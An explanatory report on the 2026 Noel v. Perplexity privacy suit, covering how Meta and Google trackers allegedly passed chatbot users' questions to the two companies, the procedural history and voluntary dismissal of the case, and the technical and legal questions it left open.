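# The lawsuit accusing Perplexity of sharing users' chats with Meta and Google

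## The case from filing to dismissal

On March 31, 2026, a man from Utah sued Perplexity AI, Meta and Google in federal court in San Francisco. He alleged that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, had built Meta's and Google's tracking code into its website and app, and that the code sent users' conversations to the two companies without the users' knowledge, even in Perplexity's Incognito mode. He dropped the suit on May 1, 2026, before any defendant had answered the allegations or any judge had considered them. The case therefore did not determine what Perplexity sent to anyone or whether sending it was illegal.

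### The parties and the complaint

Perplexity's search engine answers typed questions in writing, and users can ask follow-up questions. The company started in San Francisco in 2022. Investors valued it at $20 billion in September 2025, according to Redwood City Pulse, which cited the lawsuit. People can use the service as guests, with a free account, or with a paid "Pro" or "Max" subscription. Chats in Perplexity's own Incognito mode, which is separate from a browser's private window, do not go into the user's history and expire after 24 hours.

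Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google earn most of their money from advertising. Both also supply trackers, which are pieces of code that websites load and that send visitors' activity back to the supplier. The plaintiff alleged that Perplexity used these trackers to get analytics and marketing tools, and that Meta and Google got the contents of users' chats in return, so he sued all three companies.

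The plaintiff began the case as "John Doe" and later appeared under his real name, David Noel. He had used Perplexity both as a guest and with a registered account, but had never paid for it. He had asked it, among other things, when he and his spouse could start drawing Social Security, how to move savings from a taxable brokerage account into a Roth IRA (a type of retirement account), and whether to invest in cannabis companies. Ahmad, Zavitsanos & Mensing, a Houston trial firm with roughly 60 lawyers, represented him.

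A civil suit in a federal court starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers set out the facts as they see them, name the laws they think the defendant broke and ask the court for a remedy. Nobody checks the facts before the complaint goes on the public record. Noel's complaint was 135 pages long and made 14 separate legal claims, called counts. Of the laws he relied on, the two that matter most for what follows are the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 wiretap law that lets victims sue for fixed sums, and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), which contains the federal wiretap law. He asked for damages and an order to stop the tracking. His lawyers suggested that Perplexity was still using at least Meta's technology when they filed, although the Meta Pixel, Meta's tracker for websites, disappeared from Perplexity's site in April.

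Noel also wanted to sue on behalf of other people. In a class action, one person brings claims for a large group whose members have suffered the same alleged wrong, and the result binds all of them. The suit is only a proposed class action until a judge decides whether to certify the group, usually many months after the plaintiff proposes it.

Noel proposed two classes. The larger covered everyone in the United States who chatted with Perplexity between December 7, 2022 and February 4, 2026 and whose information went to Meta or Google. The smaller was limited to California citizens, which would have left out Noel himself. Neither included paying subscribers because, according to a footnote in the complaint, different terms and conditions apply to them and Noel had no paid subscription. His lawyers said the class had more than 100 people and more than $5 million was at stake, the thresholds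 for bringing this kind of suit in federal rather than state court.

Suits over hidden trackers were already common in California, against defendants such as hospitals and banks. The reporter Joe Dworetzky, whose story for Bay City News ran in Redwood City Pulse, searched recent litigation and found no other suit that made these tracking allegations against Perplexity or another major AI developer.

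### One month on the docket

The docket of a federal case is a numbered public list of the parties' filings and the judge's orders. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, has published the fullest account of the docket in this case, No. 3:26-cv-02803.

Noel's lawyers filed the complaint on Tuesday, March 31, along with a request that he be allowed to stay anonymous. The case listing in Law360's *Noel v. Perplexity AI, Inc. et al* (2026) also gives March 31, although a news summary on the same page puts the filing on a Monday. The case first went to Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim, and on April 2 the court's random assignment system moved it to Judge Vince Chhabria.

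Chhabria refused the pseudonym the next day. Plaintiffs in American courts normally have to give their names unless they have a good reason not to. He issued only a short docket entry, without an opinion, so his reasoning is not on record. He left Noel free to ask the court to seal particular pieces of tracked data, such as tax or financial details, that seemed too private to publish. The case's name changed from *Doe v. Perplexity AI* to *Noel v. Perplexity AI*.

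On April 10 the plaintiff's lawyers asked permission to file a corrected complaint. Chhabria agreed on April 14, and the lawyers filed it the same day. On April 17 the court issued summonses for all three defendants, which are official notices of the lawsuit, the time allowed to respond, and the risk of losing by default without a response.

Within a week, on April 24, three of Meta's lawyers entered appearances, and two more, who were not members of the court's bar, applied for permission to appear. Meta also filed an agreement giving it more time to respond to the complaint. Chhabria admitted the two lawyers on April 27. PPC Land's chronology lists no comparable filings from Perplexity or Google. The first meeting with the judge to plan the case was set for July 10.

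It never took place. Noel's lawyers filed a notice of voluntary dismissal on May 1, and the court closed the case on May 6. PPC Land says the dismissal came five weeks after the corrected complaint, but its own timeline shows a gap of 17 days. The whole case lasted about five weeks, from first filing to closure.

### What the companies told reporters

Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's chief communications officer, told reporters, "We have not been served any lawsuit that matches this description," and said the company was therefore "unable to verify its existence or claims."

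The first half of this statement fits the docket, though it can sound evasive when the lawsuit is already in the news. A complaint becomes public when the plaintiff files it with the court. Serving it is a separate step, in which someone formally delivers it to the defendant with a summons signed by the court's clerk, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Rule 4 Summons*. The plaintiff has 90 days from filing to do this, according to Florida Justice's summary of the same rule, so Noel's lawyers had until June 29. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) appeared on the evening of March 31, San Francisco time, but the court did not issue a summons for Perplexity until April 17. No one could therefore have served the company in the ordinary way in the first days of April.

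The second half of the statement, "unable to verify," is harder to take literally, because Perplexity could have looked the suit up. The complaint was a public record, Bay City News had all 135 pages, and the early coverage printed the case number. Local News Matters reported in a follow-up that Perplexity's spokesperson gave Bay City News the lack of service as the reason for not commenting, so "unable to verify" was probably a way of declining to comment.

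Either way, Dwyer's statement neither admits nor denies that Perplexity shared users' chats. A defendant has to take a position only when it files an answer, which responds to each allegation in the complaint, and Noel ended the case before Perplexity filed one. Neither the statement nor Perplexity's silence on the substance is evidence for or against Noel's account.

The trade site PPC Land wrongly reported on April 5 that Perplexity and Meta had not commented. Bloomberg's story, which Insurance Journal republished, quotes Dwyer's statement for Perplexity and reports that a Meta spokesperson pointed to a Facebook help page that bars advertisers from sending Meta sensitive information. That reply does not address whether Meta received any. Google did not respond to Bloomberg at first, but later told the news site Ars Technica that the companies using its tools control what they collect and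 have to tell their users about it.

### Dismissal without a judge

Noel did not need anyone's consent to drop the case. Rule 41(a)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff end a suit by filing a notice, without a court order, before the other side serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment. Crushendo's *FRCP 41 Dismissal of actions* gives the rule's wording as of November 5, 2026. A motion for summary judgment asks the judge to decide the case on the evidence without a trial. Noel's lawyers wrote that no defendant had served either document and that he could therefore dismiss "as a matter of right."

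The dismissal took effect as soon as they filed the notice, so the closing of Noel's file on May 6 was only administrative. In an unrelated case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Notice of Case Closing* (2025) describes such a notice as "self-effectuating," meaning that the court does not need to act.

A plaintiff keeps the right to dismiss a suit voluntarily even after the defendant files a motion to dismiss, often the defendant's first filing, because that motion is neither an answer nor a motion for summary judgment. A California woman who had sued IKEA under CIPA over Meta and TikTok trackers voluntarily dismissed her suit on December 31, 2025. IKEA had already filed a motion to dismiss that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *IKEA Dodges Website Tracking Lawsuit With Voluntary Dismissal* (2026). Noel dropped the Perplexity case at an earlier stage, before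 any defendant had presented a legal argument.

Chhabria had not certified a class, so the rule requiring court approval to drop or settle class members' claims did not apply. That rule protects members who are not in court to object. Other Perplexity users were never parties to the case, and the dismissal does not bind them.

The notice gave no reason. PPC Land quoted Kayne McGladrey, a cybersecurity commentator not involved in the case, who speculated that the move was "tactical rather than final," given recent rulings against similar wiretap claims. The blog Pixel Envy said it was unclear why Noel had given up, and that abandoning a suit does not necessarily make its claims unfounded. Batt's (2026) survey of technology litigation, *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*, also treats the legal questions as unresolved.

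### Whether the suit can come back

A dismissal under this rule is "without prejudice" unless the notice states otherwise, and Noel's notice included that phrase. This means the court has not decided anything about the claims and Noel may file them again, subject to three constraints.

Noel gets only one dismissal by notice that leaves him free to sue again on the same claim. If a plaintiff has already dismissed a suit in any federal or state court and then files a notice dismissing a second one based on the same claim, the second notice counts as a decision on the merits against him, and he cannot sue those defendants on that claim again. The restriction applies only to notices, so Noel could still dismiss a second suit and keep his right to sue if every party that had appeared signed an agreement to the dismissal. It also applies only to the plaintiff who dismissed, so Noel's dismissals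 would not count against another Perplexity user who brought the same allegations.

A second suit could also cost him money at the outset. Under Rule 41(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may order a plaintiff who refiles the same claim against the same defendant to pay all or part of the costs of the first case, and may pause the new case until he does. These costs would probably be modest because the first case was short.

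The deadlines for suing matter more. Under the federal wiretap law, a plaintiff has two years to sue from the date he "first has a reasonable opportunity to discover the violation," according to the U.S. Code text that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. That period can start before he has proof. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that it starts once the plaintiff has enough notice that a reasonable person would sue or begin to investigate.

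CIPA sets no deadline for filing suit. Federal courts in California have generally applied the state's one-year limit for suits over a statutory penalty, which makes CIPA the more urgent of the two.

Noel knew enough to sue on March 31, 2026. If the time limits run from that day, his CIPA claim would expire at the end of March 2027 and his ECPA claim a year later. The defendants could argue for an earlier start. His proposed class period ends on February 4, 2026, which suggests that his lawyers may have examined the trackers by then. If the time limits started in early February, the CIPA claim would expire in early February 2027. The month the case spent in court does not extend these deadlines, since federal courts generally treat a suit dismissed without prejudice as if it had never been filed.

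The deadline to sue is different for conversations that Noel had no reason to know about or that took place later. In a case summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson, a private jail had recorded a defence attorney's phone calls with inmates. The court held that each intercepted call was a separate violation with its own two-year deadline, and rejected a single deadline for the jail's general practice. On that reasoning, any chat that a tracker intercepted after March 2026 would have a later ECPA deadline than the ones Noel sued over. Other users' deadlines would depend on when they had reason to suspect a violation, and defendants would presumably point to the news coverage of April 2026.

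News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report that Noel has filed again. Perplexity faces a newer, separate privacy suit in the same court, *Libiran v. Perplexity AI*, which two other users, both from California, brought on November 27, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), they allege that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the addresses of the pages they visited to Perplexity itself.

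## How a tracker on a chat page can pass on a conversation

Noel's case ended before anyone had to explain in court how Perplexity's trackers worked. The general mechanism is known, because Meta and Google publish instructions for their trackers and researchers have studied how the Meta Pixel works. A tracker can reveal what someone asked a chatbot without collecting the chat itself, because a chat page's web address and title often contain words from the question.

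### Why websites install trackers

Facebook advertisers want to know whether their ads work. Meta can count the clicks on an ad, but the purchase or sign-up happens on the advertiser's website, and Meta learns about it only if the website sends Meta that information. The Meta Pixel sends it. According to *Get Started*, a Meta guide for web developers, Meta uses cookies to match website visitors to their Facebook accounts and then tallies their actions for the advertiser.

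Advertisers also use the Pixel to choose who sees their ads. They can advertise to people who have already visited their website (Meta's "Custom Audience") or ask Meta to find new people who resemble those visitors (a "Lookalike Audience"). A chatbot company could use a Custom Audience to reach people who tried the service once and never came back. Other trackers, such as Google Analytics, mainly help a company study how people find its website and which pages they use.

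None of these purposes requires the contents of a conversation. But Meta says most developers put the Pixel in a header that all of a website's pages share. On a chatbot's website, those can include the chat pages, even if the company only wanted to count sign-ups.

### What happens when a page loads

When someone opens a web page, the website's server sends the page's code to the browser. If the website uses the Pixel, this code includes a short block of JavaScript from Meta. The block makes the browser download a larger script from Meta, then a file with the settings for that website. The script then reports a "PageView" event, which means that someone has opened the page. The visitor sees none of this and does not have to click on anything.

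The report is a separate request that goes from the browser to Meta without passing through the website's server. In *PixelConfig*, Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026) worked out what these requests contain by disabling parts of the Pixel's code one at a time and comparing the traffic. A field called `dl` holds the full address of the page, and `rl` holds the address of the page the visitor came from. Two more fields identify the website's Pixel (`id`) and the event (`ev`). Meta also receives the visitor's IP address and browser type, as the recipient of any web request does.

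The same request can include the page title. Google's trackers put it in a field called `dt`. Meta's field was called `pmd[title]` in a request that lawyers suing OpenAI captured from ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). The user had asked who won the Super Bowl in 2005, and ChatGPT had titled the chat "Super Bowl 2005 Winner." A chatbot writes a new title to summarise each user's question, whereas most web pages have the same title for every visitor.

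By default, the Pixel also reports some page metadata and the buttons that visitors click. Meta says this data can include the buttons' labels. On a chat page that suggests follow-up questions, a button's label may be the question itself. According to Meta's documentation, the Pixel collects the names of form fields, such as "email," but not what people type into them unless the website chooses to share it. A standard Pixel should therefore not pick up a question from the box where the user types it.

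Many chat pages get their own address only after the user asks the first question, and the address changes without the page reloading. Meta's *Pixel for the Marketing API* describes a setting that stops the Pixel from reporting these address changes, which implies that it otherwise reports them.

Meta has added two restrictions on what the Pixel shares. One removes certain information from the end of a web address, such as a visitor's latitude and longitude. It works on labelled values like `lat=40.00`, so it would probably miss a question that forms part of the main address. The other, called Core Setup, cuts the address down to the website's domain, which would remove the question. Ghani and colleagues found Core Setup on up to 34.3% of the health websites they studied that used the Pixel, but on only 8.7% of a comparison group of popular websites. Meta usually turns on Core Setup itself,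 for websites in categories it considers sensitive.

### How Meta recognises the visitor

The chat page's address and title reveal what someone asked. To connect the question to a person, Meta needs an identifier, and the Pixel can supply several.

| Identifier | What it contains | When Meta can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| `c_user` cookie | The visitor's Facebook ID, unencrypted | When the visitor is logged in to Facebook in the same browser |
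| `fr` cookie | An encrypted Facebook ID and an ID for the browser | When the visitor is logged in, or has recently logged out |
| `_fbp` cookie | A random number that identifies the browser | Whether or not the visitor has a Facebook account |
| `_fbc` cookie | An ID for a click on Facebook or Instagram | When the visitor arrived through that click |
| `em` field | A hashed email address | When the website shares the visitor's email |

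The `c_user` and `fr` cookies are third-party cookies, meaning they belong to a different website (facebook.com) than the one the visitor is on. The browser attaches them when it contacts Meta. The `c_user` cookie is the most revealing because it contains the person's Facebook ID, which leads directly to a profile that usually shows their name.

The Pixel stores the `_fbp` cookie under the chat website's own domain, which makes it a first-party cookie. Meta's *ClickID and the fbp and fbc Parameters* gives the example `fb.1.1596403881668.1116446470`. The long number in the middle is the time when the Pixel created the cookie (August 2, 2020), and the last number is random. The cookie lasts 90 days and contains no name, but it lets Meta recognise the same browser on later visits to that website. If Meta also receives a Facebook ID or an email address from one of those visits, it could connect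 the earlier visits to a person.

Meta's *Cookies Policy* (2023) states that Meta receives information about visitors' activity on other companies' websites whether or not they have a Facebook account or are logged in. If a visitor has no account, Meta has no profile to match, but it can still recognise the browser.

A website can also share a visitor's email address, either by passing it to the Pixel directly or by turning on Automatic Advanced Matching, a feature that finds email addresses in the forms visitors fill in. Facebook (2018) told advertisers that the purpose is to match more website visitors to people on Facebook. The feature is off by default, but two earlier studies cited by Ghani and colleagues found it turned on in more than 60% of the Pixels they examined.

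The Pixel hashes the email address before sending it, using a method called SHA-256, which turns text into a random-looking string of 64 characters. Nobody can reverse the calculation to get the email address, but the same address always produces the same string. Meta already has its users' email addresses, so it can hash each one and identify the visitor if a string matches the one from the chat website.

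Hashing protects an email address from a recipient that has never seen it, but a company that receives the same hash from two websites can still tell that the same person used both. Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI notes that the Federal Trade Commission has warned companies not to treat hashed data as anonymous. The complaint also alleges that Google can "decrypt" hashed emails. That is the wrong term, but Google can recognize the hash of an address it already has.

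### Google Analytics, DoubleClick and Firebase

Google Analytics works much like the Pixel. Its code runs in the browser and reports the page's address and title to Google, along with a number from a first-party cookie called `_ga`. That number identifies the browser, so Google can tell one visitor who comes back five times from five separate visitors.

After the suit against Perplexity, Google told reporters that data sent to Analytics does not identify individuals by default, but websites can turn on features that do connect the data to people. Google's help pages, which Bursor & Fisher quote at length, describe a feature called Google signals that associates a website's data with the Google accounts of signed-in visitors. Advertisers can then show ads on a person's phone based on what that person did on a laptop. Websites can also send Google their visitors' hashed email addresses or assign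 each registered user a permanent ID. A website that uses Google Analytics does not necessarily use any of these features.

DoubleClick is Google's advertising tracker. Advertisers use it to learn whether people who saw or clicked on an ad later did what the advertiser wanted, and Google uses it to help decide which ads to show them. Its code also collects the address of the current page by default. Because the code contacts Google's own domains, the browser may attach cookies from the visitor's Google account, as it does with Facebook's cookies on requests to Meta.

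Mobile apps have no address bar or page titles, so Google's Firebase, which developers build into the app, instead reports which screens people open and what they do there. In place of a cookie, it uses an "app-instance ID," which identifies one installation of the app on one device. Whether a question reaches Google depends largely on what the developers include in these reports. If they name each event after a feature, such as "new chat," Google learns only that the person used that feature, unless the developers also include the chat's title or the question.

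### What can leave the page

A claim that a chatbot "shared conversations" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in how much they reveal.

The most serious allegation is that the text of the chat itself left the page. The Pixel and Google Analytics do not normally collect that text, although a website could add it to a custom report. Session-replay tools can collect it without that step, because they record what appears on a visitor's screen, which on a chat page is the conversation. The website's owner can then play the visit back to see, for example, where people get confused.

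For their 2026 paper *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Wang and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded the traffic. On three of them, Microsoft's session-replay tool, Clarity, received the question and readable parts of the answer. On one of the three, ChatOn, these included the advice that pharmacies like CVS and Walgreens carry home tests. Clarity also picked up the test user's name and email address, because they were on the screen. A website can prevent this by setting the tool to mask the text.

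Much more often, the tracker sends a few words of the question, contained in the page's address or title. A title such as "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" is harmless, but one that names a disease or a debt is not. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has noted that a chatbot company may instruct its system to keep sensitive details out of titles. Some addresses contain only a random string that identifies the chat.

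An address can also be an open link, which lets anyone who has it read the whole conversation without logging in. Sending Meta an open link would allow Meta to read the chat, even if the request contains none of the chat's text. Sending the link does not show that Meta opened it, because trackers collect enormous numbers of addresses automatically and a company can store an address without visiting it.

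A tracker may receive an open link to a chat without anything that identifies the visitor, or a Facebook ID with an address that reveals nothing about the chat. The data becomes sensitive when it links the visitor's identity to the chat. However, people can also identify themselves within a chat, for example by pasting in a CV or a tax form, and an open link would then expose their identity along with the rest of the conversation.

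### A constructed example

Suppose that someone visits a chatbot's website as a guest, without an account, and asks, "How do I move savings into a Roth IRA?" The guest is logged in to Facebook in the same browser. The website and all the identifiers below are fictional. The website creates a page for the chat at this address:

```
https://chat.example/search/how-do-i-move-savings-into-a-roth-ira-x7Kq2
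```

The Pixel then makes the browser send Meta a request like this one, which is split over several lines here to make it easier to read:

```
https://www.facebook.com/tr/?id=123456789012345
  &ev=PageView
  &dl=https://chat.example/search/how-do-i-move-savings-into-a-roth-ira-x7Kq2
  &rl=https://chat.example/
  &pmd[title]=Moving savings into a Roth IRA
  &fbp=fb.1.1767225600000.1234567890

Cookie: c_user=100000000000001; fr=[encrypted ID]
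```

Meta can identify a guest whom the website cannot, because the `c_user` cookie contains the guest's Facebook ID. Using a chatbot without an account therefore offers little protection against a tracker that recognises the browser from other sites.

If the link is open, Meta could load the address and read the whole chat. That might include the guest's savings, age and income, none of which appears in the request. It might also include anything the guest added later, if the page shows the latest version of the chat.

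If the link needs a login, Meta would see only a login page and not the rest of the conversation, including the amounts and the answer. But the request would still include the page's address and title, so Meta would learn that this Facebook user asked about moving savings into a Roth IRA, and when.

The company could avoid most of this by using an address like `chat.example/c/x7Kq2`, a title like "Chat" and a login requirement. Meta would then learn from the same request only that the guest had used the chatbot at a certain time. Jazlan and colleagues recommend that chatbot companies keep words from the question out of page titles and remove chat identifiers from the addresses that trackers receive.

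### Server-side tracking

The request in the example comes from the guest's browser, so the guest could see it with the developer tools built into most browsers. A website can also send data to Meta from its own servers, using Meta's Conversions API. The visitor's browser has to send information to the website for the site to work, and the website's server then passes some of it to Meta.

The sample message in Meta's documentation contains a purchase of $142.52, the buyer's hashed email address and phone number, and the ID of the click that brought them to the website. Meta also recommends that websites include the `_fbp` cookie's value when they have it, which lets Meta connect a report from the server to reports from the same visitor's browser.

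A chatbot company's servers have the full text of every conversation, which they use to generate answers. The company could in principle send any of that text to Meta, though the Conversions API does not require this and advertisers have little use for the text. Outsiders cannot check whether this happens, because researchers who record a browser's traffic can see what the browser sends to the company but not what the company's servers send to anyone else. Checking would require the company's own records, which a plaintiff can demand only if a lawsuit gets far enough.

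### What blockers, refusals and browser settings can stop

Ad blockers compare each request with a list of known trackers and stop the ones that match. A good blocker would stop the request in the Roth IRA example, so Meta would receive neither the address nor the cookies. A blocker cannot stop a server-side report, because it never passes through the browser.

Blockers can also miss trackers that send data through the website's own domain. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT's website send data to an address on chatgpt.com in the format of two outside analytics services, Datadog and Statsig. A blocker that filters requests by domain would have trouble telling these requests from those the chatbot needs to work.

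Rejecting cookies stops a tracker only if the website has connected its cookie banner to that tracker. Meta's *General Data Protection Regulation*, a guide to European privacy rules for websites that use the Pixel, describes a command that holds back the Pixel's reports until the visitor agrees. The website has to use this command on every page. A suit filed against the retailer Ace Hardware in March 2026 alleges that trackers kept running after visitors had rejected all non-essential cookies.

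Safari and Firefox limit tracking by default, partly by restricting third-party cookies, while Chrome had no comparable protection when Jazlan and colleagues ran their tests in 2026. Without third-party cookies, the request in the example would lose `c_user` and `fr`, and Meta would no longer receive the guest's Facebook ID. Meta would still receive the address, the title and the `_fbp` value, which is part of the request's own address. Ghani and colleagues found this first-party cookie turned on for up to 98.4% of the websites whose Pixel settings they examined, largely because it is the default.

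Logging out of Facebook has a similar but weaker effect, since the `fr` cookie can remain. A private browser window does more because it opens without the cookies from normal browsing. But it does not hide the page's address from a tracker, and anyone who logs in to Facebook or gives the chatbot an email address in that window can become identifiable again.

A chatbot's own incognito mode does not change anything in the browser, so trackers stop in that mode only if the company has built its website to turn them off.

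## What the complaint said was shared

Noel alleged that trackers on Perplexity's chat pages sent Meta and Google what people asked, along with details that could identify them. News reports often summarized this as Perplexity sharing "complete transcripts," a phrase from the complaint, but the detailed allegations are narrower and depend on the type of user. Guests were the most exposed, because anyone with the address of a guest's chat could allegedly read the whole conversation. For people with accounts, the specific allegations mostly concern their first question, the suggested follow-ups they clicked, and their email address.

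### The trackers Noel named

PPC Land lists six tools from the complaint. The Meta Pixel and the Conversions API belong to Meta, and Google Ads, DoubleClick, Google Analytics and Firebase belong to Google. Google Ads code tells an advertiser which clicks on its Google ads led to a sign-up or a purchase. Noel's lawyers wrote that Perplexity's website made a visitor's browser download trackers "automatically and instantaneously" on the first visit, before the visitor typed or clicked anything. The Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal says this happened at login, but the allegation also covered guests, who never log in.

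Noel's lawyers could have tested the allegations about browser trackers with developer tools before they filed. Testing the mobile app takes more work, but researchers can do it by routing a phone's traffic through a computer that records it.

Use of the Conversions API isn't visible in the browser, so Noel's lawyers could only infer that Perplexity used the API. The inference is reasonable because Meta built it to work alongside the Pixel, but many websites use the Pixel alone.

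A browser test in early 2026 also shows only what the website sent that day, while Noel wanted to represent people who had used Perplexity since December 2022. Perplexity could have added trackers or changed their settings at any point in those three years. Archived copies of the website's code might show when the site included the Pixel, but not what Meta received from a particular person's chat.

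### What each kind of user allegedly shared

In the complaint, a "subscribed" user is anyone who created an account, even a free one, and a "non-subscribed" user is a guest, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity, Meta, Google Hit With Privacy Suit*. The table lists what Meta and Google allegedly received from three groups.

| | Guests | Free account holders | Paying users in Incognito mode |
|---|---|---|---|
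| Opening question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggested follow-up questions they clicked | Yes | Yes | Not specified separately |
| Email address | No sign-up email to send | Yes | Yes |
| Chat address | Yes, as an open link | Yes | Yes |
| Whole conversation | Yes, through the open link | Alleged, by an unclear route | Alleged, by an unclear route |

The opening question was allegedly shared through the chat's web address. Noel's lawyers wrote that if an account holder asked, "What is the best treatment for liver cancer?", the browser would send Meta and Google the whole question in a "full-string URL," which seems to mean a web address containing every word of it. Since the Pixel reports page addresses by default, Perplexity would only have had to put the question in the address to share it.

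Perplexity suggests follow-up questions that users can click instead of typing their own. The Pixel reports button clicks by default, which would explain why the allegation covers the suggested questions. PPC Land's list omits follow-up questions that users typed, but the complaint presented the list as a minimum.

Noel also alleged that the trackers collected enough information to identify people. Redwood City Pulse mentions email addresses, Facebook IDs, IP addresses and details of the user's device and browser. *Is Your AI Chatbot Snitching?* (Aiello, 2026) adds location. Noel's lawyers argued that Meta and Google could match these to a name and home address.

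### How a "complete transcript" could reach Meta or Google

Aiello reports the allegation that guests' full conversations were publicly accessible at their web addresses, which would have let Meta read them by opening the links. Whether Meta ever did so is a separate question, which press accounts blur. Redwood City Pulse describes technology that "allows" Meta and Google to access the full text of chats, which fits an open link. Local News Matters makes a stronger claim, that the trackers sent the text of both questions and answers. If Meta never opened the links, it would have many opening questions and web addresses, but no answers.

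The links also expired, at least under the rules in Perplexity's help pages. In *Where did my threads go?*, Alexis Camacho explains that chats ("threads," in Perplexity's terms) created without logging in expire after 14 days and that nobody can recover them. Gomez gives the same period in another help page. Meta or Google would therefore have had two weeks to open a guest's chat, but any words from the question in the address would stay in their records after that. The help pages are undated, and Perplexity may have had a different rule earlier in the period that Noel sued over.

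It is much less clear how Meta and Google would have received account holders' chats. Noel's lawyers wrote that the two companies received "complete and partial transcripts" of his chats. He had used Perplexity both as a guest and with an account, so the complete transcripts may have come from his guest chats and the partial ones from his account. That reading fits the detailed allegations. A complete transcript of an account holder's chat would have had to reach the companies another way, such as through an open link the user had created to share it, or a custom report in which Perplexity included the text. Perplexity could also have sent the text from its own servers, but PPC Land's account of the Conversions API allegation mentions only "web events and user interactions."

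Redwood City Pulse also reports the claim that chat information reached Google and Meta before Perplexity saw it. This could be true of a question, if the browser contacted Meta first or at the same moment, but not of an answer, because Perplexity has to receive the question before it can answer. The order matters because the wiretap claims depend partly on whether an outsider read a message in transit.

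### Noel's chats and the people he wanted to represent

Besides Social Security, the Roth IRA and cannabis companies, Noel had asked Perplexity about other possible stock trades and the rules for Canadian companies that buy back their own shares. He also asked for tax and legal advice. According to MediaPost, his lawyers said these chats included personal information about his family's finances, his tax obligations and his investment portfolio. He had believed the chats were private and was "dismayed to discover" that Perplexity had shared them.

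Some of these questions reveal almost nothing by themselves, since anyone might ask about Canadian share buybacks. A question about when he and his spouse can start drawing Social Security suggests that he is married and thinking about retirement, but the amounts in his accounts would more likely come up later in the chat. How much Meta or Google could have learned about him therefore depends on which chats he had as a guest, because the address of a guest chat would have opened the whole conversation. The press accounts don't include that detail.

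They also do not mention any ad that Noel saw because of something he had asked. The complaint's account of targeted advertising relied on hypothetical users, such as the person asking about liver cancer, who might later see ads for cancer clinics or alternative therapies. Noel's lawyers also cited studies in which many users turned to chatbots with problems they were reluctant to discuss with other people, including relationships and sexuality, and argued that Perplexity's friendly tone encouraged users to confide in it. This helps explain why a leak could be harmful, but it is not evidence that one happened.

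Noel's proposed classes included only people whose information went to Meta or Google. Someone whose ad blocker stopped every tracker would not be in either class unless Perplexity had sent that person's information from its own servers. So a list of Perplexity's users would not be enough to identify the members of either class.

Noel's lawyers wrote that "even paid users" who turned on Incognito mode had their conversations shared, along with their email addresses. They cited these subscribers to show how far the tracking went, but both classes left them out and the lawyers sought no money for them. Free account holders who used Incognito would have been in the class. It is unclear from the press accounts whether Noel ever used the mode himself.

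### What Incognito mode told users

Perplexity showed a notice to people who turned on Incognito mode. The notice, which Batt quotes from the complaint, said "You're incognito" and then told users that their threads "won't save to your history and expire after 24 hours."

Both parts of that notice are about storage. Perplexity could keep both promises while a tracker sent the chat's web address to Meta. A chat started on Monday afternoon would expire on Tuesday afternoon, but this would not delete whatever Meta had received.

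Noel's lawyers called the mode a "sham." The notice alone only weakly supports this claim, because it did not mention other companies. Perplexity's other descriptions of the mode are stronger evidence. Redwood City Pulse quotes the company as promising "anonymous threads," but a chat is not anonymous to Meta if it arrives with the user's email address or Facebook ID.

Camacho's help page calls Incognito chats "private conversations" and recommends them for "sensitive queries you don't need to save." A person deciding whether to ask about a medical diagnosis could reasonably read this as an assurance that outsiders would not see the question. Perplexity could reply that the same sentence is about chats expiring, so "private" refers to the user's history. It is unclear whether the page had this wording during the period Noel sued over.

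Google is more explicit about Chrome's similarly named mode. Its *Browse in Incognito mode* warns that websites using Google services still share information about visitors' activity with Google, including for advertising. Noel alleged that Perplexity gave its users no such warning and that its landing page offered no way to reach a privacy policy.

### Data in return for advertising benefits

Noel's lawyers described the tracking as a deliberate exchange in which Perplexity received "advertising and analytics benefits" for users' data. Batt's summary of the complaint refers to Perplexity "selling" Noel's messages, but the press accounts describe no payment from Meta or Google.

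Perplexity sold ads on its own website and bought ads elsewhere to attract users. Only the ad buying has much to do with the Pixel.

Perplexity began selling ads in November 2024, with sponsored follow-up questions and paid placements beside its answers. Whole Foods Market was among the first partners. According to TechRound, Perplexity labelled the ads as sponsored and said its own technology, not the advertisers, would write the answers to sponsored questions. It also told advertisers it would not share users' personal information with them. In a pitch deck from August 2024, described by PPC Land, Perplexity expected to charge more than $50 per thousand views and listed health and finance among the target categories. It evidently saw commercial value in sensitive topics, but it could place an ad beside an answer about health using the question on its own servers, without sending anything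 to Meta.

Perplexity stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025, according to EMARKETER, and began phasing out its existing ads late that year. The Financial Times reported the change in February 2026, and other outlets summarised its story differently. heise online's *Fear of losing trust* reports that executives had no plans to pursue advertising further, while TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026) adds that the company had not ruled out a return. The executives said they worried that ads would make users doubt the answers.

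Perplexity's phase-out of ads does not undermine Noel's claim, because the Pixel mainly serves companies that buy ads from Meta. Perplexity could stop showing ads to its users and still want to know whether its own ads on Facebook or Instagram brought in new users. Noel's lawyers suggested that Meta's technology was still on the website at the end of March 2026, months after the phase-out began, which would be consistent with that use.

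Digiday's *'Our marketing is not a bullshit machine'* cites an estimate by the ad-tracking company MediaRadar that Perplexity spent nearly $3.5 million on media in 2025, including search and social media ads. OpenAI spent nearly $90 million. The Perplexity figure does not show how much went to Meta or Google. In October 2025, Perplexity also ran sponsored posts for its Comet browser that linked to a page on perplexity.ai, according to CiOL. A company running such a campaign has an ordinary reason to install trackers.

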